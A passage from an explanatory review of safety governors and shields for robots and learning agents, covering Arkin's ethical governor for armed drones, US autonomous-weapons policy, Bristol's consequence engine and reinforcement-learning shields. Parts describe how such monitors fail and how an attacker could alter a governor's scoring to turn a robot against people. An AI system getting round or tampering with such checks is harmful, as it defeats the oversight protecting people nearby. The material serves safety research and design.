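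Arkin and colleagues partly provide for mistakes with a second module, the *ethical adaptor*. After each attack, it compares the observed damage with the expected damage. If the damage is worse than expected, it raises a number called "guilt", which stays raised for the rest of the mission. (They stress that the robot doesn't feel anything.) As the number grows, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it disables them all until humans have reviewed the mission, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding it.

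In their example, a drone attacks a target expecting no civilian harm, but two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. With a maximum of 100, the new guilt is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

Each civilian death adds 1, exceeding the permitted level of civilian casualties adds 50, and exceeding the permitted level of building damage adds 25. The factor of 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. A more important mission would have a lower factor, so the same deaths would produce less guilt. The weights are arbitrary placeholders.

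The adaptor can limit repeated mistakes, but only after the first one causes harm. It also needs a correct count of the victims. In the example, forces on the ground discovered the two deaths. If a drone mistook civilians for soldiers and nobody on the ground corrected it, it might count them as enemies in its own assessment, and the guilt figure would stay at zero.

### Can software apply the laws of war?

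About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Their concerns include who would be accountable for the weapons' use and whether the weapons can comply with two requirements of the laws of war. *Distinction* requires telling combatants from civilians, and *proportionality* requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

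Both are hard to turn into formal rules. A person's status can change in seconds, and it depends on conduct and intent as well as appearance. A soldier who crouches to put down a rifle may look much like one who crouches to aim it. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. Arkin's governor avoids this problem by using its five levels of importance and its table of permitted damage, so people make the hardest judgement before the drone takes off. The target's importance rating may be out of date by the time the drone finds it.

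Arkin accepts part of this objection. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin says it is currently impossible to capture all the laws of war in software, so the system should work only in very narrow situations where few rules matter, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. Arkin would also use it only in high-intensity combat or wars between states, not in counterinsurgency, where fighters often mix with civilians. The example of the front line and the town supports that restriction.

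However, a narrow situation can still require difficult judgements. Arkin's rules for clearing a room are simply not to shoot civilians or people who have surrendered. But having few rules does little to help the robot recognize a surrender in a dark room full of frightened people.

Arkin also argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with human soldiers, who commit war crimes too. The project's hypothesis was that these weapons could ultimately behave more humanely than people do. This could be true even if the weapons made some mistakes. But testing the hypothesis would require error rates for soldiers and machines in similar situations, which the simulated demonstrations didn't provide.

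Arkin addresses accountability with another module, the *responsibility advisor*. An operator must accept responsibility before lethal force becomes available. During the mission, the operator can stop an attack with what Arkin described to *Communications of the ACM* as a "big red button". If the operator insists on an attack that the governor has blocked, the advisor gives the reason for the block, two people must approve the attack, and military lawyers receive a message so that they can review the attack afterwards.

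This makes responsibility clear when people overrule the governor. It also means that two people can get past every prohibition, although they will leave a record. Responsibility is harder to assign when the governor permits an attack because the sensors misidentified a civilian as a soldier. The operator accepted responsibility without seeing that target, while other people set the certainty threshold, wrote the formulas and built the sensors. The military could decide that the operator is responsible for everything, but the operator may have had no way to prevent the mistake.

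### A version for patients and caregivers

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for healthcare in a project with Tufts University, funded by the US National Science Foundation. People with early-stage Parkinson's disease can lose movement in their facial muscles, which makes their emotions harder to read and can damage their relationship with a caregiver. A robot with the *intervening ethical governor* is meant to help when a conversation between patient and caregiver goes wrong.

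The group replaced the laws of war with rules from occupational therapy guides. If the patient or caregiver starts yelling or walks out, the governor has the robot step in with a strong corrective response. For milder problems, a version of the ethical adaptor estimates the patient's shame and embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, and uses the robot's non-verbal cues to keep the relationship from getting worse.

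The healthcare version makes a robot act because of what people do, whereas the military version stops a robot from acting. It is no longer an external governor in the usual sense, although it has much of the same structure. It also has the same weak point. Arkin told Weng that the hard part is recognizing when someone's dignity is being harmed. In February 2017, the group was testing the system with people aged 50 or older, using recorded sessions and questionnaires, and planned to work with Parkinson's patients in the project's final year.

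### Military use and US policy

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded a governor like Arkin's. Arkin told Weng that the group built the system as a proof of concept, not for use in the field. Asked earlier whether the Pentagon would use it, Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in their work and get "little or no feedback".

It is unclear how many existing weapons would need an ethical governor. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Yet the same paper describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

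US policy does not ban them. The main document is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as well as many that leave the choice of target to a person. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the 2023 version has these main requirements:

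- **Human judgement.** Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to control the weapon or approve each target.
- **Testing.** The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. If it can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Changes to how it operates, including changes from machine learning, require new tests.
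- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must notify Congress.

A governor could break off an attack, but the directive sets requirements for the whole weapon and leaves the design to its developers. The testing requirement also removes one advantage of a separate module, because a change to the core controller can require retesting the whole weapon even if the governor stays the same.

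These requirements may have changed since. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rushed rewrite, asking what would protect US troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions, since no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also plans to create a dedicated command for these weapons.

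In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put some of the rules into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Arkin's 2009 design had an off switch and recorded its reasons. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply the error rates that the Georgia Tech demonstrations lacked.

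## A robot that simulates consequences before it acts

A group led by Alan Winfield at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor that predicts what each action would lead to, whereas Arkin's checks a proposed attack against written rules. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call it a *consequence engine* in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. It simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, and runs in parallel with the robot's normal controller. The controller can work without the engine, but while the engine is running, its scores for the possible actions determine which one the controller selects.

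### One decision cycle

In the group's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. Every half second, the engine takes their latest positions and headings and simulates each action the robot could take next. It then gives each predicted outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision scores 4. With four possible actions, the scores are:

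| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole, but the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine sends the controller only the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it sends the actions that are least dangerous for the person. Here, it sends only "ahead right", so the robot causes a minor collision to keep the person from falling into the hole. If the person were nowhere near the hole, the engine would send both "ahead left" and "stand still", and the controller could pick the one that suited its goal.

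The rule gives the person absolute priority. The engine would choose an action that lowered her danger from 10 to 9 even if it sent the robot into the hole. But if her score were 10 for every action, all the actions would count as "equally safe" for her, and the engine would choose based only on the robot's safety.

The real robot chose from about 30 actions, each a point to drive to on a grid around the hole and the goal. Computing time limited the number of actions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could run 30 simulations of 10 seconds each in every half-second cycle. Because there were so many actions, the group calculated their scores with a formula. It favoured points near the goal, but if the simulation showed someone in danger, a stronger term favoured points near that person.

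### The hole experiments

The group used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, with one or two of them standing in for people. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The governed robot had the hole's location, while the stand-ins drove straight at it. The stand-ins had sensors for avoiding obstacles, so the governed robot could save one by blocking its path and making it turn aside. The simulator ran on a laptop, and a camera system tracked the robots. The experiments therefore tested the governed robot's decisions but not its ability to perceive danger.

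On its own, the governed robot avoided the hole every time. With one stand-in, it prevented the fall in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't state how many runs there were. For the last experiment, they placed two stand-ins at equal distances from the hole and ran the test 33 times. The robot saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 runs and neither in 14 runs.

In those 14 runs, the robot had enough time to save one of the stand-ins. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the robot sometimes "dithers". The videos show it starting towards one stand-in, detecting danger to the other almost immediately, and turning round, by which time it is too late to reach either.

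The design caused this because it had no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger, and the engine made a new choice in each cycle with no memory of the last one. Suppose that going to the first stand-in scores 0.81 and going to the second scores 0.80. If a tiny change in position reverses the scores half a second later, the robot changes direction. The successful runs depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, and the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in early enough to finish the rescue.

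Starting afresh also helped, because new measurements kept correcting the simulation's errors as the robot approached a stand-in. The group deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. That makes sense for choosing whom to save, but a rule to finish a rescue once it has begun doesn't require a view on whose life matters more. Such a rule would probably have saved one stand-in in most of the 14 failed runs.

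### Humanoid robots and proofs

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. Their governor, the *Ethical Layer*, enforces a new action only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best option. This margin prevents needless switching, but they tested it with only one stand-in for a human, so we don't know whether it would stop a robot from switching back and forth between two.

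The humanoid version also considers far fewer actions. It infers the person's destination from the direction of their gaze, then simulates at most five options: two marked locations and three points along the person's predicted path. Its scores follow the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety last. In four experiments, the same code produced these results:

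- With no orders and nobody in danger, the robot abandoned a dangerous destination for a safe one.
- When the stand-in ordered it to go to the dangerous place, it went.
- When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way.
- When it had an order to go elsewhere, it blocked the stand-in first and carried out the order afterwards.

A few successful demonstrations can't show that a governor always chooses correctly. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the 2014 engine as a separate program and checked it on a simulated 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. They used a model checker, a tool that examines every possible run of a program. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. They couldn't prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes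 lay between the robot and the person.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues gave the governor its own planner, which adds rescue actions when none of the controller's proposals would keep the person safe. An ordinary controller proposes actions that serve its own task, and these rarely include rescues, so the 2014 design required adapting the controller's core software to offer every point on the grid. The newer governor also logs its reasoning. It compares actions law by law, because a single combined score is hard for people to interpret and for a model checker to handle. Bremner and colleagues verified these decisions against Asimov's laws, but they acknowledge that such a proof shows only that the robot acts for the right reasons given its beliefs, which may be false.

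### A governor that is easy to replace

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) found that a small change to the scoring could make such a robot compete with the person it was supposed to help, or act against them, since the robot needs the same predictions to prevent harm as to cause it.

External governors have a serious weakness, because an attacker with access could replace one as easily as an engineer can. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers and about users or technicians who choose bad settings, but they worry most about hackers, who might alter a whole fleet of driverless cars. Manufacturers could encrypt the rules or have each robot check them with a secure server, but a determined attacker might steal the keys.

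It is also unclear what a robot should do if the check fails. In an earlier draft of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) suggested disabling the robot, but in the 2018 version they suggested letting it run without its ethical rules. Disabling the robot isn't always safer, since a car that shuts down on a motorway could cause a crash. In the draft, they still advocated ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse, but by the final paper they doubted the wisdom of building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots at all.

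That conclusion applies most strongly to governors with wide powers. The Bristol governors could send a robot anywhere in the arena, so anyone who altered the scoring could too. Tampering with a governor that can only brake can still be dangerous, but the attacker can't use it to steer the robot at someone. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk by limiting what the governor can command, though one that can only brake can't carry out rescues.

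### Prediction compared with fixed rules

A fixed rule against touching people would have prevented the rescue in the hole example. Simulation can detect when following such a rule would do more harm than breaking it, and when doing nothing would cause harm. Nobody has to write a separate rule for each case.

A simulator can only predict what its model includes. The 2014 robot had a pre-programmed map, so it would have driven into a hole that wasn't on it. It also simulated only 10 seconds ahead. Simulating 30 seconds ahead would have left time to test only 10 actions per cycle instead of 30.

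The model of people was cruder still, because it assumed that they would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. This worked for stand-ins that covered 0.7 metres in 10 seconds, but a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers that distance in half a second, the time the engine takes to complete one cycle.

Frequent updates correct errors about where a person is, but they don't reveal what the person intends to do. If someone plans to stop at the edge of the hole, the engine will still predict a fall, and the robot may bump into them for no reason. The humanoid version also relies on the assumption that people stop when the robot comes within half a metre, but a person who walks around the robot would still reach the danger. A rule such as "stop if anyone is within two metres" doesn't depend on guessing people's intentions, although it will often stop the robot unnecessarily.

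Smaller errors are easier to handle. In one of Bremner and colleagues' experiments, the robot misjudged travel times and reached the stand-in from the side, but it still blocked the way because it replanned about once a second. The robot got onto the stand-in's path in time when it had an extra rule favouring meeting points where it would arrive early and wait.

### Simulators that robots learn from data

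Engineers can write a simulator for small robots and a square hole, but writing one for sweets falling out of a bag would be extremely hard. Recent governors therefore use a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded camera images and actions to predict what will happen next. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model in a safety filter for a robot arm.

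The filter does most of its prediction before the robot starts work. People label recorded images that show a failure, such as spilled sweets. A learning algorithm then trains inside the world model to estimate, for each situation, whether the robot can still avoid failure. These estimates define an approximate safe set. The algorithm also learns a backup policy. In operation, the filter predicts only one step ahead, and the backup policy takes over if the estimated safety is too low. In one simulated test, a robot arm knocked two blocks. The filter marked the situation as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen over by step 28.

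Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained one policy with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. The arm still spilled sweets in about a quarter of its 15 filtered runs, but only one of those runs lost 5% or more of the bag's contents. Even a perfectly trained filter would protect against failures only as the world model represents them.

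That representation can be badly wrong. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data never showed a robot entering the forbidden area. When the simulated robot entered it, the world model predicted that the robot would jump instantly to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction could approve the dangerous action.

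*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) makes the filter more cautious when its predictions fail. At each step, the filter compares the predicted situation with what the sensors show. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of possible situations it considers, and it acts as if the worst of them were true. The Bristol engine also used new measurements to correct its predictions, but it didn't become more cautious after errors.

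Cao and Bansal compared four filters, including their own, in 480 runs on a real robot arm, using recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. However, it can react only after errors appear, and it has no formal safety guarantee.

A filter can also be too cautious because its world model discards important details. If a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical after the model compresses the images, the filter must treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs. The one that gave the filter its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This is evidence for giving a governor its own perception instead of having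 it share the core controller's.

A governor also needs accurate predictions for actions that the robot doesn't take. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, argue that the usual tests of world models don't measure this. They trained one model on successful demonstrations and another on similar data with random changes to the actions. The two predicted what happened next about equally well, but the second predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% better on one task and 48% better on another. So far, this test works only in simulation, because it requires trying different actions from exactly the same starting point.

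## Shields computed from a specification

The Bristol engine simulated one future for each action while the robot was moving. A shield is computed beforehand by software that works through every future a simplified model allows, so it needs no simulation while the robot moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea from earlier work on conventional control software to agents that are still learning.

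The computation starts from a specification and an *abstraction*. The specification must contain only *safety* rules, which require that something bad never happens. The abstraction is a model, without probabilities, of what the world might do after each action. As with other governors, the model can be crude if it errs on the side of caution.

Software combines the specification's automaton with the abstraction and treats the result as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment chooses what happens next, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The *winning region* is the model's safe set, the states from which the agent can avoid losing no matter what the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

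### A water tank with a slow valve

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres enter the tank if the valve is open, and up to 1 litre leaves whether it is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

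The model divides the water level into 100 one-litre bands. The automaton has six conditions, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds. That makes 600 combinations. Two more states, one for failure and one for any behaviour the model rules out, bring the game's total to 602.

The software finds the losing states by working backwards from failure. At the low end of the tank, where a level below 1 litre counts as failure, the search goes like this:

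1. The level is between 1 and 2 litres, and the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds. Opening it would break the three-second rule, and keeping it closed could take the level below 1 litre. The agent can lose either way, so these states are losing.
2. The level is between 2 and 3 litres, and the valve has been closed for one second. It has to stay closed, so a second later the level could be between 1 and 2 litres, which is a losing state from step 1. This state is therefore losing too.
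3. The level is between 3 and 4 litres, and the valve has been open long enough to close. Closing it could lead to the losing state in step 2, but leaving it open is safe. The state isn't losing, but the shield blocks "close".

The search finds no more losing states at this end, so the agent can close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. At the other end, the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

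Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as the model permits. It blocks an action only if the environment in the model could then force a violation. It does so even if that violation is very unlikely in the real tank.

The model can also be wrong. Suppose a leak drains 3 litres in one second, which the abstraction rules out. This is a win for the agent in the game, since a shield can only be expected to work when the world fits its model. So after the leak, the shield as published would allow every action. A real tank would need an alarm or a backup controller for this case.

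### Before or after the choice

The longer version by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A *preemptive* shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a *post-posed* shield replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. A preemptive shield needs a learning program that accepts a list of safe actions. Common algorithms such as PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that accept one, according to a review by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With a post-posed shield, the agent needs no information about the shield.

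The agent can also give a post-posed shield a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list and chooses a different action only if all of them are unsafe. The agent can then learn from several actions at once by updating its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the one carried out.

A post-posed shield must stay in place after training, because the agent may still propose actions the shield would reject, even if it was penalized for each rejection.

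Under certain conditions, a learning algorithm still converges when a shield is added. The shield and the world together form another Markov decision process, so any algorithm that provably finds the best policy in such a process will find the best policy that the shield allows. The agent must be able to observe the shield's state, unless the state of the world already reveals it. In the tank example, the agent must be able to observe how long the valve has been open. If the shield picks replacement actions itself, the probabilities it uses must stay the same throughout training. The result doesn't cover neural-network learners that have no convergence proof without a shield.

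### Effects on learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on simulated tasks. Each shield took less than seven seconds to compute on a desktop computer. In one task, a car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it still crashed into walls at the end of training, but with one it never crashed. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the shielded agent cleared the maze from its first game. In the water tank, all the agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

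The learning is faster partly because a crash usually ends a training run, so an agent that never crashes spends more time in situations where it can earn rewards. But Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because the agent may learn something useful about its task from unsafe states.

Penalties for rejected actions can also do harm. Alshiekh and colleagues compared four shielded agents in a grid with a moving obstacle. The agents ranked either one or three actions and learned with or without penalties. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. Krasowski and colleagues found that such penalties improved performance on average in their two control tasks, so whether to penalize rejected actions probably depends on the task.

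An agent that scores well may still need a shield. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety rules for 31 Atari games and found that the best agents then available broke most of them. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to cross a slippery cliff beside a lava field and earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

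### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield of this kind treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a certain one. If a gust of wind could blow a drone into a building no matter what the drone does, every action counts as unsafe and no shield exists.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead. For each action *a*, they compute *v*(*a*), the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. If *v*\* is the lowest of these values in the current state, the shield allows *a* when

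δ × *v*(*a*) ≤ *v*\*.

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At 0, the shield blocks nothing, and at 1 it allows only the safest action, or all the actions tied for safest.

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, right or up, and the table gives the probability that a ghost catches it within ten steps. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows any action with at most twice the lowest risk:

| Situation | Left | Right | Up | Highest risk allowed | Actions allowed |
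|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts some way off | 2% | 3% | 10% | 4% | Left, right |
| Almost surrounded | 40% | 60% | 90% | 80% | Left, right |
| One completely safe route | 0% | 0.0001% | 10% | 0% | Left |

The shield always allows at least one action, so the agent never gets stuck. But when Pac-Man is almost surrounded, the shield allows a move with a 60% risk even though a safer one is available. When one route is completely safe, the shield blocks an action with even a one-in-a-million risk, just as an absolute shield would. Lowering δ would allow that action only if δ reached 0, which would turn the shield off.

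To get the probabilities, the group counted the ghosts' choices of movement in small mazes. They left the food pellets out of the model, since pellets affect the score but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. This cut the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead and analysed each ghost separately. Even so, the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core.

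The results below are for 300 training games in each maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield helped greatly in the small mazes, but ghosts still caught Pac-Man in many games. Three or four ghosts can slowly surround Pac-Man, and a shield that looks ten steps ahead may detect the danger too late for it to escape. In a second task, a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts. Shielding its decisions at only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

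The group also loosened the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress. This is practical, but it violates the convergence result's condition that the shield's restrictions stay the same over time.

### Small risks add up

A limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole trip. Koenighofer and colleagues show this with a shield that uses a fixed limit. Suppose a robot takes four steps, and at each step it can be careful, with no risk, or hasty, with a 10% risk of a crash. The limit for the trip is 10%. The shield allows the hasty action at every step, because the robot could be careful from then on. A robot that is hasty at all four steps has a 34% chance of crashing (1 − 0.9⁴).

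The shield could keep track of the risks the robot has already taken, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that even this can't solve the problem completely. The proof uses an example much like this one. A lift takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and one where the robot is certain to crash, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad route on either floor alone is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both floors always crashes.

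When the robot arrives on the first floor and chooses the bad route, the shield cannot detect what the robot would have done on the second. It has to block the bad route on at least one floor, which means overriding a policy that was within the limit. So no shield can keep every policy within the limit without overriding some that already are. If the limit is zero, this conflict disappears because the bad route is unacceptable on either floor.

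Heck and colleagues instead propose a shield that starts strict and allows more as it processes records of what agents have done. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but may need a very large number of records before it becomes permissive.

A shield that allows some risk can work better than one that allows none. In a demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone delivered a package in a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. A zero-risk shield made it fly around a building. Shields that limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. Agents with these shields learned faster and received more reward than agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

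### When the robot can't observe everything

The shields described so far require the robot's exact state, which real sensors often can't determine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the shield tracks every state the robot could be in, given its past actions and observations. If the robot could be in either of two cells, and one has a trap to its south, the shield blocks "south" even if the robot is 99% likely to be in the other cell. The model therefore needs to include which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

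The tests used six simulated grid worlds, with models of up to about 6,000 states. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and 3 minutes. The table shows the average number of violations across the six worlds for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and could commit at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
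|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues switched the shield off gradually by applying it at random, with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The agent then experienced the consequences of some unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them. When they switched the shield off suddenly, the agent, which had relied on it completely, had to learn which actions to avoid without any protection.

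Gradually releasing an agent from its shield is useful when the shield is overcautious and an occasional violation does little harm. But agents released this way still committed a few violations after training, so the shield should stay on wherever a single violation would be serious.

The shield's effect on learning speed varied a lot. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. A shielded learner in that maze therefore finds the reward much earlier. In another world, where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield raised the success rate of random moves only from 1% to 8% and made little difference to learning, because it rarely had anything to block.

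A shield can make performance worse. In one task, a rover whose movements were unpredictable had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The shield made it turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise get stranded. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover ran out of time, while the unshielded one often reached the goal by taking the risk.

### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model is correct. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Arkin's governor likewise couldn't protect a hospital that the sensors had missed.

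The number of states is the other main difficulty. The water tank needs about 600 states, two tanks need 360,000, three need 216 million, and four need about 130 billion. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. If the tanks are independent, engineers can compute a separate shield for each, much as Jansen and colleagues analysed each ghost separately. This doesn't work if the tanks share a pump that can fill only one at a time. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits such a problem into parts that share information, so that computers can work on them in parallel.

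Engineers often lack a reliable model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates one from samples, using a range for each probability instead of a single figure, and computes the shield for the worst values in each range. As the samples accumulate, the shield allows the agent to earn more reward. The guarantee holds only with high confidence, because the true probabilities could lie outside the estimated ranges.

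Other designs don't use an explicit model. *ProSh* (2025) trains a *critic*, a function that estimates the risk of each action, and its safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. *RECREG* (2026) can also learn such a critic directly, together with a backup policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high. These shields are easier to apply to new problems, but they rely on a learned component, which is harder to check than a model an engineer wrote.

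Most of the evidence still comes from games and grid worlds. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the uses in robotics and autonomous driving as "first steps". Physical robots move continuously, so their motion doesn't divide neatly into a limited number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) handles continuous motion with a learned statistical model and a backup controller. The method balanced a pole on a simulated cart without failure. It also avoided failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but only because the shield used the backup controller instead of the learned policy at every step.

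## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The idea of a backup controller is older than shielding and came partly from the problem of upgrading software. Factories and armed forces kept outdated computers running because a faulty replacement could shut down a plant or cause an accident. The computer scientist Lui Sha addressed this with the *Simplex architecture*, set out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex combines two control subsystems to get the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). It is an early form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches from a complex, high-performance controller to a simple, trusted one when necessary.

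Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast new program sorts a list, and if its output fails a check, the system uses bubble sort, a slow method that is simple enough to prove correct. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the new program.

An aircraft can't undo a bad maneuver, so the monitor has to switch to the backup controller while it can still recover the aircraft. A better backup can recover from more situations, so the monitor can wait longer before switching, which gives the complex controller more freedom.

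Engineers could instead build several complex controllers and let them vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, stresses that having one simple and reliable component for the critical functions matters more than the number of different versions. A small calculation shows why. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the usual formula for the chance that a component works throughout a mission of length *t*, which is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is its failure rate. Suppose λ equals the component's complexity divided by the effort spent on developing it. The full controller has a complexity of 1, the team has 10 units of effort, and the mission lasts one unit of time:

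- One controller that gets all the effort works 90% of the time.
- Three controllers that share the effort equally each work 74% of the time, and at least two of them work 83% of the time.
- If the team spends half its effort on a backup with a tenth of the complexity, the main controller works 82% of the time and the backup 98%. At least one of them works 99.6% of the time.

The last figure assumes that the two fail independently and that the monitor always switches in time. In practice, much of the difficulty shifts to the monitor.

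### How the F-16 system works

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this arrangement to a human pilot. It is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or because hard turns have drained blood from the brain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

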